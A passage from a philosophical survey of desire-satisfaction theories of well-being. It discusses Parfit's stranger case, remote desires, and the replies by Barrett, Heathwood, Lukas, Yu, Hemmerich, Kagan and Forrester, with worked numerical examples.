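The most serious charge is circularity. Barrett reports that Rosati (2006), in *Darwall on Welfare and Rational Care*, raised a similar objection to Darwall's theory. A related problem arises for the view that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want for you. That version of you might despise you for your ignorance and wish you ill. Arneson (1999), in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, describes an adviser whose only aim is to advance your well-being. But as Heathwood points out in the handbook chapter,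 what is good for you then seems to be whatever someone who wants what is good for you would want for you.

Barrett's theory would be circular if wanting something for your own sake just meant having a desire whose satisfaction is good for you. He answers that a desire's target, the person for whose sake you want something, is a psychological fact. You can want something for a friend's sake that isn't good for the friend, so wanting something for someone's sake can't just mean that getting it would be good for them.

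On a subtler version of the objection, to want something for your own sake is to want it *as* something good for you. Barrett doubts that even this would make the theory circular. He compares it with a crude moral relativism on which an act is wrong if most people believe it is wrong. This relativism may be false, but it explains wrongness by appeal to people's beliefs about wrongness, not wrongness itself. He admits that a theory of well-being with this form would still be somewhat unsatisfying, because we would want to know what people have in mind when they think of something as good for them, and the theory would have no independent answer.

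His main reply is that the proposed account of targets is false. He imagines a parent telling an adult son that his debauchery may well be making him very well off, but that the parent wants him to be a good person. The parent wants this for the son's sake, even if it makes him worse off. Barrett also imagines that he wants, for a friend's sake, the friend's campaign for a local ordinance to succeed. The friend wants the ordinance only for the sake of poorer neighbours, so Barrett does not think that passing it will make the friend better off.

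The ordinance example won't convince someone who rejects Barrett's theory, because they may think the friend does benefit from winning. The parent is a better example, but it creates a new difficulty. Suppose the son comes to agree with the parent. He now wants to be a good person, for his own sake, while believing it will make him worse off. On Barrett's theory, becoming good benefits him in proportion to the strength of this desire, so if the desire is strong enough, his belief is false.

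Barrett can accept this, since he thinks that becoming morally upright benefits people who want it for their own sake. People can be wrong about their own welfare, and the theory depends on their desires, not on their beliefs about what is good for them. But he answered the circularity objection by arguing that we can want things for people's sake that aren't part of their welfare. If parents can want such things for their children, it is hard to see why people could not want them for themselves. The more independent the idea of a target is from the idea of well-being, the less obvious it is that the target determines who benefits.

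### Can people tell for whose sake they want something?

People can often tell whether they want something for their own sake, as when they order dessert, or for someone else's, as when they give blood after a disaster. Darwall's work on care suggests what evidence to look for in less obvious cases. He thinks we can recognise care by what it explains, even if we can't define it. Someone who cares about a person will feel sad on that person's behalf when things go badly, which a frustrated desire alone would not explain. If a daughter loses an award, a father who wanted it for her sake will be sad for her, while one who wanted it for his own sake will feel let down.

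We may learn much less from his choices. If the two fathers want the award equally strongly, they may drive their daughters to the same number of rehearsals and refuse the same bribes. Economists can estimate the strength of a desire by offering people gambles, but gambles on whether the daughter wins won't reveal for whose sake her father wants it. We could ask whether he would still want her to win if nobody knew he was her father. But a father who lost interest would probably have wanted the public credit, which is a difference in what he wants rather than in how he wants it.

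People also like to think well of their motives. The father may sincerely say that he wants the award for his daughter's sake, and she may know that he doesn't. A theory can be true even if its verdicts are hard to check, so this objection isn't decisive. Heathwood (2019) remarks in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that a theory of welfare is no more likely to be true because it makes welfare easier to measure.

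A more serious worry is that there may sometimes be no answer to the question of for whose sake someone wants something. Many devoted fans would be baffled, even after thinking hard, if asked whether they want their team to win for their own sake, the players', the club's or nobody's. Yet Barrett's theory implies that the answer determines whether the victory benefits the fan. It would be easy to reason the other way and say that fans must want victory for their own sake because it is obviously good for them. Barrett's claim about spouses may rest on the same kind of reasoning. The theory gives us little help when we can't identify a desire's target without first deciding who benefits, though the father and the award show that we sometimes can.

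The theory also requires us to say how much of a desire is for the person's own sake. In the table about Overvold's father, it matters whether that share is 30 or 110 of the 120. He could probably say that he wanted his sons to go to college mainly for their sake, and that would be enough to show that his death was a sacrifice. But nobody could expect him to say how much he would gain from their graduation.

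### The last slice of pizza

Heathwood's restriction avoids the question of whose sake a person wants something for. He distinguishes two senses of "want", using an example from Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, Gosling longs to go for a walk in the country. A note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and with a sinking heart Gosling visits him instead. Gosling might later say that he didn't want to visit at all. Someone could reply that he must have wanted to visit the man more, since he was free to take his walk.

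Heathwood thinks both remarks are true. In what he calls the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to get it, and people's choices show what they want most. In the other sense, to want something is to be genuinely attracted to it, finding it appealing and viewing it with some enthusiasm or pleasure. Gosling wanted to visit the man only in the behavioural sense. Heathwood proposes that only genuine attractions matter to well-being, and that their strength depends on how attracted the person is, which need not match what the person would choose.

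The distinction lets Heathwood explain a kind of self-sacrifice that his earlier work left unexplained. For example, you and a good friend both secretly crave the last slice of pizza. You say you are full and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening but never regret your choice, because you think it was right. Heathwood explained the father's sacrifice by the decades of other satisfied desires the father gave up, but you give up almost nothing except the slice.

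Suppose your craving has strength 6 and your behavioural desire for your friend to have the slice has strength 8. If both count, giving it away is worth 8 − 6 = 2 to you and eating it is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so the generous choice is better for you. If your friend's having the slice holds no appeal for you, Heathwood counts only the craving. Giving the slice away is then worth −6 and eating it is worth 6, so the generous choice is a small sacrifice.

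Most people would find their friend's enjoyment at least somewhat appealing. If it appeals to you with strength 2, the totals are −4 and 4. Or you might love to see your friend enjoy the slice and be disgusted with yourself at the thought of taking it. If these attitudes together have strength 7, giving the slice away is worth 1 and eating it is worth −1. Heathwood accepts that here the selfless choice is also best for you, and supports this with the same comparison with hedonism he uses for the sports fan.

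Barrett reaches the same verdict in the first version, because you want your friend to have the slice for your friend's sake. But he must also reach it in the last version, unless you are being generous partly for your own sake. Heathwood's verdict on the last version seems better, because if the slice has lost most of its appeal for you and you are delighted to see your friend eat it, it is hard to believe you would have been better off taking it.

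Heathwood also applies the distinction to Parfit's addict. He suspects that the daily injection holds no real appeal for the addict, who would then gain nothing from it. If it does appeal and has no bad effects, Heathwood thinks the addiction benefits the addict much as a new hobby would. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring a global theory.

One objection is that the restriction leaves out too much. A being to whom nothing ever appeals might still play chess to win, and some people think that winning would be good for it. They may be picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, but Heathwood says that Spock does find things appealing, and even cries. A being that did not mind losing would be more like a chess computer, and he thinks that winning would not benefit it. Some readers will disagree, especially if the being has spent a long time on the game, but that may be because they think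 achievement is good in itself, whether or not anyone wants it.

### A warm wish for a stranger

Parfit's strong and sympathetic desire for the stranger to recover sounds like genuine attraction. If it is, Heathwood's restriction does not exclude it, and the recovery can still benefit Parfit. Likewise, if Ana warmly hopes that the sick man will recover, his fate makes the same difference of 8 to her total as it did on the unrestricted theory, but it makes no difference if she merely thinks she ought to want him to recover.

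Heathwood says in a note that his solution to the problem of remote desires does not rely on this distinction. In the handbook chapter, he appeals to awareness instead.

The restriction still excludes some remote desires. Heathwood discusses Fred Feldman's example of Lois, who overhears museum visitors say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She would choose avoiding that fate over almost anything else. If the strength of a desire depends on such choices, she benefits enormously from overhearing them, because she now has a very strong desire that is certain to be satisfied. But she knows that dinosaurs are extinct and feels nothing about the prospect, so on Heathwood's theory she gains nothing.

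Heathwood connects this with Hume's observation that something good causes a violent passion when it is near and only a calm one when it is remote. People who say they want humanity to flourish in the 29th century probably feel little about it, so the restriction would give their desire little or no weight. But weak feeling is a poor guide to whether something belongs to a person's own life. Many people feel nothing about their pensions, though Heathwood can explain why a pension is good for them by pointing to the attractions they will have when they are old. The problem also remains for the few people who are passionate about the distant future.

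Pallies (2025) defends a similar theory in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*. He argues that our attitudes make something good for us if we are disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for us if we are disposed to take displeasure in it. He imagines three violinists playing at a party. Newbie would be thrilled to have the guests' attention but expects to be ignored. Diva takes attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. Paycheck only wants the money. All three are so absorbed in playing that they never learn whether anyone listened. Pallies thinks that an attentive audience is very good for Newbie, that an inattentive one is very bad for Diva, and that neither is especially good or bad for Paycheck.

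If he is right, the gain from getting something need not equal the loss from not getting it. Ana might gain 4 from the sick man's recovery but lose only 1 from his death, if his recovery would delight her and his death would sadden her only slightly. But the theory agrees with the unrestricted desire theory that a stranger's recovery can be good for her even if she never hears of it, because a disposition to take pleasure in it is enough.

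Barrett's and Heathwood's restrictions therefore exclude different desires:

| Desire | Counts for Barrett? | Counts for Heathwood? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's warm wish, for the stranger's sake, that he recover | no | yes |
| the witness's cold resolve to do her duty | no | no |
| Lois's wish, for her own sake, not to be eaten by a dinosaur | yes | no |
| a mother's warm wish, only for her daughter's sake, that she flourish | no | yes |

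A desire theorist could adopt both restrictions and count only what a person finds genuinely appealing and wants for his or her own sake. This would exclude Parfit's wish and Lois's, but also the mother's, which is harder to accept. If her wish should count because she cares so warmly about her daughter, warmth alone can't explain why Parfit's should not. Heathwood can still point out that the mother will probably hear how her daughter is doing, while Parfit will never hear about the stranger.

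## Counting every desire

Each restriction discussed so far lets in some desires that seem irrelevant or leaves out some that seem to matter. Lukas thinks desire theorists should stop looking for a better one and accept that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit. He wants to persuade people who already find desire theories attractive that cases like the stranger's are no reason to restrict them, but he isn't trying to prove the unrestricted theory.

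Parfit's objection rests on the premise that he is no better off if the stranger recovers and no worse off if the stranger dies. Lukas denies this premise. Many philosophers find it obvious, so he also has to explain why it seems true if it is false.

### The recovery and the wish for it

Lukas agrees that the stranger's recovery has nothing to do with Parfit, which might be why people believe the premise. We can't infer from the recovery what Parfit thinks, feels or does, or even whether he exists, and in the example it has no effect on him. But the unrestricted theory counts the combination of the recovery and his wish for it as good for him, and this combined state does have something to do with him. Lukas thinks a thing's intrinsic value for a person depends on its intrinsic properties, and the combined state has properties that the recovery lacks. So the combined state may be good for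 Parfit even if the recovery has nothing to do with him.

This removes a bad argument for the premise but gives us little reason to reject the premise itself. Suppose Parfit owns brown shoes and the stranger recovers. That combination involves Parfit too, but nobody thinks it is good for him. Lukas needs the further claim that wanting something connects a person to it in a way that matters to well-being. Desire theorists already say this about the deceived businessman, who is badly off because he wants love and doesn't have it. They can't easily treat Parfit's desire as no more relevant than his shoes unless they can point to another difference between the two men.

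### One desire among millions

Lukas suggests that the premise is appealing because people have so many desires, perhaps millions or even billions over a lifetime. Some are about life as a whole, but many more are about small things close at hand, such as scratching an itchy ear or making a room less stuffy. People's desires cluster around what matters to them, so the tennis player Roger Federer presumably has far more desires about tennis than Lukas does. Lukas pictures all of a person's desires as a sphere, with desires about oneself in the dense core and desires about family, friends and work further out. Desires about strangers, if a person has any, are near the edge, and a desire about the number of atoms in the universe is further out still.

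When we imagine being Parfit, we notice that we have just one fairly mild desire about the stranger. His recovery won't help us get any of the things we care about most, so we conclude that it makes no difference to how well off we are. Lukas thinks we are entitled to conclude only that the difference is negligible, because we wouldn't have the desire at all if we didn't care a little whether the stranger recovers.

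Ana's case was misleading in this respect because she had only three desires. The sick man's fate changed her total by 8, and her total was only 8. With a realistic number of desires, her total might be 50,000. A difference of 8 would then be about one part in six thousand, and nobody comparing the two lives would notice it.

But in Parfit's example we judge a single event, and people can recognise very small benefits when they consider them one at a time. Relief from an itchy ear hardly matters to a life, yet few people would say it does no good. If the stranger's recovery is a benefit of roughly that size, its size can't explain why it seems to be no benefit. Lukas could reply that people feel the relief of an itch but don't feel the recovery. That would mean we overlook benefits and harms that nobody feels, yet most people who hear about the businessman recognise the harm to him.

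### The man who befriends strangers

Lukas's explanation also depends on remote desires being few and weak, so Yu imagined a version of Parfit who forms strong desires about one stranger after another. When Ana had a hundred such desires, they added 400 to her total. Lukas can't say that each of them counts for less because it is remote, since he rejects that kind of restriction.

Lukas might say that we shouldn't trust our reactions to such an unusual person. He replies similarly to a case about a man with only two desires, where he says that strange results in strange and improbable cases don't count against the theory. But it isn't so strange to have many strong desires about strangers. Suppose a hospital chaplain prays every night for patients she has met once and will never see again, and over thirty years she prays for thousands of them. On the unrestricted theory, how well her life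 has gone depends heavily on what happened to those patients after they left. If most of them died within a year, her life may have gone much worse than that of a colleague who cared less, even if neither ever learned of the deaths and both enjoyed their work equally. Lukas may be right that most people are mainly concerned with themselves, but this conclusion about the chaplain is still hard to accept.

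### Wanting to know

Yu agrees with Lukas that the recovery benefits Parfit, but thinks we overlook the benefit for another reason as well. Parfit's description of the case leaves out a desire that a real person in his position would probably have, the desire to know whether the stranger recovered. Yu calls this a hidden desire, because readers assume it without noticing. When the stranger recovers and Parfit never hears about it, his desire for the recovery is satisfied but his desire to know is not. If the first has strength 5 and the second has strength 3, he gains 5 − 3 = 2. In a more typical case, he would find out about the recovery and gain 5 + 3 = 8. Yu thinks we mistake the smaller gain for no gain.

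People usually want to know whether they have got what they want. Someone who wants their mother to be happy will probably also want to know whether she is. Yu cites the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins, who argues that caring about something includes caring what happens to it, which makes a person want to find out. Yu argues that people want to know even when they expect bad news, so the pleasure of hearing good news can't be their only reason. The explanation also covers the other standard examples, since nobody can find out whether the number of atoms is prime, what Napoleon's favourite colour was or how people will live in the 29th century.

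Yu considers an objection about timing. If Parfit's desire to know whether the stranger will recover is frustrated from the day they meet, the loss comes long before the gain and can't hide it. Yu answers that the desire is conditional, because Parfit wants to know the outcome only if there is a fact to know, and there is no such fact until about the time the stranger recovers. Philosophers who think there are already facts about the future will reject this answer. Yu's weaker reply to them is that a gain of 5 is still smaller than the usual 8 and so easier to miss.

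The account has another problem, because Parfit won't hear what happened if the stranger dies, either. We can extend Yu's figures to all four possibilities:

| | Parfit finds out | Parfit never finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger recovers | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| The stranger dies | −5 + 3 = −2 | −5 − 3 = −8 |

Not knowing makes Parfit worse off by 6 whether the stranger recovers or dies. So he is 10 better off if the stranger recovers, whether or not he finds out. Yet many people who hear the story would say that if Parfit never finds out, the stranger's fate makes no difference to his well-being. The hidden desire can't explain that reaction, only why the recovery seems to leave Parfit little better off than he was before.

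Yu also tries to show directly that a remote desire can matter, by comparing two versions of Parfit. Both meet the sick stranger, who later recovers without either of them hearing about it. Neither wants to know what happened, or wants not to know. The only difference is that one wants the stranger to recover and the other has no such desire. Yu finds it plausible that the one who wants the recovery has a slightly better life, and thinks this is more compelling when we stipulate that he doesn't want to know.

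Some readers will agree, but the Parfit who wants the stranger to recover is also the kinder man, and they may be responding to that. Suppose instead that one Parfit wants it to have snowed last night in a town he once visited, and it did, while the other has no desire about it. Fewer people would say that this makes the first man's life better. The wish is also sillier, which could also affect their judgment, but the case suggests that kindness accounts for some of the appeal of Yu's example.

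Other versions of the case are also a problem for Yu's account. In Lukas's version, Parfit has no wish to learn the outcome, so the recovery should be worth the full 5 and look more like a benefit than it did in Parfit's original story, but it is doubtful that it does. Yu can reply that it is hard to imagine a realistic person who wants something without wanting to know whether it has happened. But Barrett's man, who hears of the recovery while he still wants it, should gain 8, and Barrett sees no benefit to him either.

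The hidden desire does reduce the benefit in the case of many strangers. Suppose Ana wants, with strength 3, to know what happened to each of her hundred strangers, and she never finds out. Their recoveries then add 100 × (4 − 3) = 100 to her total instead of 400. That is still ten times what she gets from her novel, and with enough strangers the total would be as large as before.

Yu concedes that a remote desire can also be much stronger than the desire to know. Someone might spend far more time and money helping people living centuries from now to flourish than finding out whether they will. If the two desires have strengths 50 and 3, the net gain is 47. Yu thinks people who see no benefit in such cases might come to accept a small one, but that far fewer would accept a large one. Yu therefore claims only to have given the best response so far that leaves the standard desire theory intact,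 not to have solved the problem.

Because of this limit, Yu's explanation is weakest for many of the people with the strongest remote desires. The more unselfishly people care about strangers, the less it may matter to them to hear the outcome. Someone who gives anonymously to famine relief, for example, may strongly want the victims to live but hardly mind whether anyone reports back.

### Wanting what is already so

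Yu's comparison of the two Parfits assumes that it is better to have a desire satisfied than frustrated. It also assumes that someone with an extra satisfied desire is better off than someone who never had the desire. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that this second assumption implausibly implies that people can improve their lives by coming to want what is already the case.

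A desire is trivially satisfied, in Hemmerich's sense, if what the person desires is already the case when they form the desire. An adult's new desire to live past the age of five is an example. Hemmerich describes forming one of these desires at school, though they may sound too odd for anyone to have. A friend mentioned Euler's identity, an equation that many people find beautiful, and Hemmerich wanted it to be true. It was already true, and Hemmerich still wanted it to be true after learning of the proofs.

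In the main example, Gertrude turns 80 and forms the desire to live past 70. She wants this for its own sake, because she thinks a good life should reach a certain length. Hemmerich assumes that she doesn't feel grateful or glad about her age, since those feelings might be good for her in their own right. If the desire has strength 5, the unrestricted theory implies that she is 5 units better off as soon as she has it. She then forms equally strong desires to live past 65, 60 and 55, which brings her total gain to 20, but it is hard to believe that she has gained anything.

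One reply is that the later desires add nothing, because anyone who lives past 70 must also live past 65. Hemmerich answers with the case of Halima, who is adopting a child, Irene. Halima wants to care for Irene as her child, and has always wanted to be a mother. Satisfying the first desire guarantees that the second is satisfied, but both seem to count. Even if the reply works, Gertrude still gains 5 from her first desire.

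Lukas could accept that Gertrude gains, since his theory already allows people to do better by coming to want what they have. Someone who comes to love the town where she has to live, for example, does seem better off. But she presumably also enjoys walking through its streets, and Hemmerich has removed any such enjoyment from Gertrude's case. Perhaps all that remains is that Gertrude would be disappointed to discover that she was only 69. A desire theorist might deny that this is enough for a desire. Even if it is, satisfying that desire seems unlikely to make her life better.

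The question also arises when someone gives up an old desire for a new one. Yu discusses Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests and become one, or take a pill that will make her want just as strongly to be the pilot she already is. If only these two desires matter, she will be equally well off either way. Yu thinks she probably also has a hidden desire, such as to keep the ambitions that make her who she is. Suppose the ambition has strength 5 and the hidden desire strength 3. Becoming an astronaut is then worth 5 + 3 = 8, and taking the pill is worth 5 − 3 = 2. Yu accepts that the two options would be equal again if the pill also gave her a satisfied desire of strength 6 to lose her old ambitions. The hidden desire explains why Faith should usually refuse the pill, but it doesn't help with Gertrude, who gives up nothing.

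Hemmerich considers a similar reply for cases like Gertrude's, that people's aversion to acquiring trivially satisfied desires cancels the gain from satisfying them. But few people have ever thought about such desires, let alone formed an aversion to acquiring them, and the gain from enough new desires would outweigh the aversion anyway. Counting only informed desires doesn't help either, since Gertrude already knows how old she is.

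Desire theorists could exclude desires that are already satisfied when the person forms them, but Hemmerich objects that the timing would then matter too much. Dorothy's desire to live past 50 would count if she formed it one second before her fiftieth birthday, but not if she formed it on the stroke of midnight. We could also exclude desires that are almost certain to come true without anyone trying to satisfy them. But suppose Eve badly wants to see her friend Florence. Seeing her would then be good for Eve if they had arranged to have coffee, but not if they happened to be on the same train and were bound to run into each other when they got off. Excluding every desire that is almost certain to be satisfied would treat the two meetings alike, but Eve would gain nothing from either, and nobody could benefit from a favourite lunch that they were sure of getting.

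The remaining option is to change how the theory adds up desires. It could measure well-being by the proportion of a person's desires that are satisfied, weighted by strength. When Ana finishes her novel and the sick man recovers, she scores 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. But if she forms a trivially satisfied desire of strength 5, she scores 19 out of 25, or 76 per cent, so she still gains. This method also gives a perfect score to a severely depressed person whose only remaining desire, to stay in bed, is satisfied.

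A theory on which frustrated desires are bad but satisfied desires add nothing would avoid the problem, since Gertrude's new desires would not change her total. But then no life could score above zero, no matter how many of the person's desires were satisfied. Hemmerich adds the case of Beth, a prisoner who longs to be free. She could try to escape through a tunnel, which would probably work, or take a pill that is certain to remove the longing. Life outside would frustrate her other desires about as much as prison does, so on this theory she should take the pill. In *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*, Barrett (2021) defends adding up satisfied desires against the objection that it gives implausible results when people gain or lose desires. If he is right, desire theorists may do best to keep adding up satisfied desires and accept that Gertrude is better off.

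Many restricted theories face the same choice. Gertrude's desire is about her own life, and its object requires her to exist, so it passes Parfit's test and Overvold's. If she has it for her own sake, it passes Barrett's too. But the unrestricted theory must also count desires that are both trivially satisfied and remote. Hemmerich thinks this makes Lukas's position harder to accept. It is easier to believe that some imaginary eccentric benefits from getting what he wants, however pointless, than that you, with no interest in arithmetic, would be better off if you came to want 396 + 575 to equal 971.

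## Whether subject matter, knowledge or timing explains the case

Lukas and Yu think the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit, and they try to explain why it seems not to. Most other philosophers accept that it doesn't benefit him but disagree about why. Parfit's story allows several explanations, because the recovery happens in somebody else's life, Parfit never hears about it, and he may have stopped wanting it by then. Philosophers who favor the first explanation restrict what the relevant desires can be about. Those who favor the second require that the person know the desire has been satisfied, and those who favor the third require that the person still have the desire when it is satisfied.

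### One change at a time

Suppose Parfit forgets the stranger within a month, and the stranger recovers ten years later without Parfit hearing of it. We can change one detail at a time and see whether the recovery starts to look like a benefit to him.

In another version of the case, Parfit keeps wanting the stranger to recover but still never learns of the recovery, and his day goes on as usual when it happens. His life doesn't seem to have gone any better than it would have if the stranger had died. If it hasn't, losing the desire can't be the only reason he seemed to gain nothing in the first version.

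If Parfit also hears the news of the recovery, Forrester thinks he is better off and mentions the relief he would feel, while Barrett still sees no benefit. A case in which Parfit hears the news and still wants the recovery, but takes no pleasure in it, might settle the disagreement. Heathwood (2006) argues in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that there could be no such case, because being pleased that something is so just is wanting it for its own sake while believing that it is so. Forrester has a similar view. Barrett can accept that the pleasure is good for Parfit and deny only that the satisfied desire is, but Heathwood and Forrester don't think Parfit could have one without the other in this case.

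We can avoid that dispute by comparing two pieces of news. Suppose Parfit learns from one letter that the stranger has recovered, and from another that his own poem has come first in a competition with no prize. He has wanted both equally strongly and for equally long, and both please him equally. If the poem's success still seems to benefit him more, neither knowledge nor timing can explain why. Readers who see no difference have less reason to think that the subject of a desire matters.

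If Parfit dies before the stranger recovers, he again seems to gain nothing. But he already seemed to gain nothing when he was alive and ignorant of the recovery, so we can't use this version to tell whether his death matters. To test that, we need to replace the stranger with someone whose recovery could plausibly benefit him.

So suppose the patient is Parfit's daughter, whom he hasn't seen for years and will never hear about again. Many people who think the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit will be less sure about hers. Parents usually care much more about their children's recovery than a stranger's, but we can suppose this stranger affected Parfit so deeply that the two desires are equally strong. If his daughter's recovery still seems to matter more to his well-being, his ignorance can't be the reason, since he is equally ignorant of both recoveries. The subject matter of the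 desires can't be the reason either, because both are about someone else's health. The difference seems to lie in his relationship with her or, as Barrett would say, in his wanting her recovery partly for his own sake.

The daughter's case also tests whether it matters that the father is alive when his desire is satisfied. Suppose her fever breaks at three in the morning while he is asleep in another country, and he dies in his sleep at four. If he had died at two instead, he still would not have known of her recovery, and it is hard to believe that living two hours longer makes her recovery any better for him.

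### Nothing in it for him

Kagan's explanation of why Parfit gains nothing applies to the daughter as much as to the stranger. The blog post *Welfare and the Good Life* (2005) quotes the main passage from Kagan's essay "The Limits of Well-Being". Kagan writes there that a benefit must make an intrinsic difference in the person, since "Otherwise there would be nothing in it for him." Intrinsic properties are those that something has apart from its relations to other things. Having a headache is an intrinsic property of a person, and having admirers is not. The argument is roughly this:

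1. An increase in well-being is an intrinsic benefit to the person.
2. An intrinsic benefit to a person must change that person's intrinsic properties.
3. A person just is a body and a mind.
4. So an increase in well-being must change the person's body or mind.

The stranger's recovery makes Parfit someone whose wish came true, but it doesn't change his body or mind. If he hears about the recovery, his mind does change, so he may benefit. This argument doesn't depend on what his desire is about.

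Lukas replies, as he did with the duplicate in another universe, that we should look at the person's life instead. He imagines two worlds in which he wants the number of atoms to be prime. The number is prime in only one of them, because the other has an extra atom outside his body. His body and mind are the same in both worlds, but his life includes a satisfied desire in one and an unsatisfied desire in the other. He counts this as an intrinsic difference between the two lives, just as he counts being in St. Louis as part of his life, though not of his body or mind.

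Kagan anticipated this possibility, saying in a footnote quoted in *Welfare and the Good Life* that it is much less plausible that a life consists only of facts about a body and a mind. But Kagan suggests that a person's being well off may then differ from their life's going well, a distinction Kagan later defended in *Me and My Life*. Kagan could therefore accept that Lukas has described two different lives, and even that one is better, but still deny that Lukas is better off in it. Lukas's reply works only if asking about someone's well-being is the same as asking how good their life is for them. He assumes that it is, and the example of the atoms doesn't support this.

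Kagan's narrow idea of well-being makes well-being less important. As quoted in the post, Kagan accepts that in many cases it will matter far more to pursue personal goods outside a person's body and mind. The deceived businessman would then be just as well off, but he would lose something that matters a great deal. *Welfare and the Good Life* questions the point of this revision, because someone who used to promote people's welfare could go on promoting the same things under two names.

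A later note on the post objects that Kagan relies on different senses of "affecting" someone. The note doesn't spell out the objection, but it might go like this. If a man's wife stops loving him, this affects him in the sense that he becomes an unloved husband, even if his body and mind stay the same. Plausibly, whatever harms him must affect him in this broad sense. To exclude unknown betrayals, Kagan needs a narrower sense, in which affecting people means changing their bodies or minds. But in the broad sense, the stranger's recovery affects Parfit too, because it makes him a man whose wish came true. So we can't say, using either sense, that the businessman loses something and Parfit gains nothing.

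### What Parfit believes

Heathwood explains the case by Parfit's lack of any belief about whether the stranger has recovered. According to the theory he calls Subjective Desire Satisfactionism, a person benefits at a time if they want something for its own sake and believe that they have it. The benefit equals the strength of the desire, and a person who believes they don't have what they want loses the same amount. The belief need not be true. The stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit because he has no idea that it has happened, and it doesn't matter that the desire is about somebody else.

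Suppose that, while Parfit still wants the stranger to recover, a hoaxer writes to him that the stranger is well. On Heathwood's theory, Parfit benefits as much as he would from a true report. He also benefits if he is convinced, when he meets the stranger, that the stranger will recover. This benefit lasts as long as he keeps both the desire and the belief, even if the stranger dies the next week.

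The theory has the same trouble with the deceived businessman as hedonism does. Lukas objects that it implies the people deceiving him do him no harm and have no reason to feel guilty. The implication about guilt doesn't follow, because deceiving someone can be wrong even if it doesn't make him worse off. On harm, Heathwood replies that the businessman's life ranks high in well-being, and that we judge it unfavourably because it ranks low in other ways, such as dignity or achievement. For those who disagree, he suggests a version of the theory on which satisfaction is worth more when the belief is true.

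Forrester thinks the belief that a desire is satisfied has to be true, because a desire theory ought to require that people actually get what they want. Otherwise, someone could get a better life by deceiving themselves whenever that was easier than satisfying their desires. On his view, people benefit only while they have a desire, it is satisfied, and they are aware that it is. By awareness he means conscious knowledge, so a lucky guess is not enough.

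Forrester also requires people to recognise the thing as what they wanted. Forrester's example is Lois Lane, who wants to kiss Superman but not Clark Kent, unaware that they are the same man. Similarly, Parfit might read in a newspaper that a Mr Finch has recovered from a rare disease. If he never learned the stranger's name, he doesn't realise that this is the recovery he hoped for, so on this view he gains nothing from it.

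Forrester supports the awareness requirement with the case of twins, Ann and Beth, who have the same desires. Both want their town to refurbish its park, but only Ann is aware that the work has begun. Forrester thinks Ann is better off and that only an awareness requirement can explain this. But a hedonist could explain it by saying that Ann is pleased and Beth is not, and Yu could explain it by saying that Beth's desire to know is frustrated.

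A more powerful example is a person who has all their desires satisfied but has excellent, misleading evidence that none are. They are miserable every day, yet a theory without an awareness requirement implies that they are perfectly well off. That is very hard to believe, but satisfied desires might still count for less, rather than nothing, when people are unaware of them. Forrester needs them to count for nothing if Parfit is to gain nothing at all. The example may also be impossible, since Heathwood holds that nobody can be miserable without having some desires frustrated.

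Forrester answers the appeal to a desire to know with the case of a dog that wants its owner to be home while the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know whether its desire is satisfied. Still, it seems to benefit only when it discovers that the owner is there. This is a good reply to the view that every desire comes with a desire to know whether it is satisfied. But perhaps the dog wants its owner's company, which it doesn't have while the owner is behind a closed door.

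### Two men with no belief either way

Yu argues against every version of the requirement using two agnostic businessmen, who have no belief about whether people love and respect them. People do love and respect the lucky one, and he seems to Yu to have the better life.

Suppose each man's desire has strength 10. The middle column below gives Heathwood's theory. The last column gives a theory that Yu constructs, on which people gain only if they have what they want and believe they have it, and lose only if they lack it and believe they lack it.

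| | Unrestricted theory | Belief alone | Belief and fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| loved, and believes it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| unloved, but believes he is loved | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| loved, with no belief | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| unloved, with no belief | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The theory that requires both can explain why the deceived man is worse off than a man who knows people love him, but it can't explain any difference between the two agnostics. Forrester's stricter condition doesn't help, because neither of them is aware of having what he wants.

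The lucky agnostic and Parfit each get what they want and have no belief about it. If the agnostic benefits and Parfit doesn't, ignorance can't be the reason. A defender of the awareness requirement might answer that only benefits need awareness, and that unknown frustrations are still bad for people. The unlucky agnostic would then be at −10 and the lucky one at 0, which gives the expected ranking. But on this view the stranger's death would be bad for Parfit even if he never heard of it, and someone who doubts that the stranger's recovery helps Parfit will probably doubt that too.

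Love and respect may be good for people whether or not they want them, and this may be influencing our judgment of Yu's example. Suppose instead that two men want something less valuable, which is for their colleagues to call them by an old nickname in their absence. Neither has any idea whether this happens, and only one gets his wish. It is much less obvious that his life is better. An objective list theory can explain why the love matters more than the nickname, whereas on the unrestricted desire theory they matter equally if the desires are equally strong. Yu's example is therefore better evidence against an awareness requirement on well-being in general than for the claim that every satisfied desire benefits people.

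In Barrett's case, by contrast, the man hears about the recovery and still seems to gain nothing. If Yu and Barrett are both right, a person can benefit from a satisfied desire without knowing about it, and knowing about it is not enough to make a satisfied remote desire a benefit. Barrett's judgment is easier to dispute, since hearing good news that you have waited years for does seem good for you. But someone who disputes it should also say that the letter about the stranger benefits Parfit as much as the letter about his poem.

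### When the desire has gone

The concurrence requirement says that a satisfied desire benefits people only if they still have it when it is satisfied. The usual argument for it is that people's tastes change. Heathwood imagines that all his life he has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party he comes to prefer easy listening. It would be odd to say that playing rock and roll benefits him.

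Lukas answers with a man who for years had a desire of strength 10 to retire to Florida, and now has a desire of strength 1 to live anywhere else. On the unrestricted theory, he scores 10 − 1 = 9 if he moves to Florida and 1 − 10 = −9 if he lives elsewhere. The theory seems to imply that he should live somewhere he doesn't want to live.

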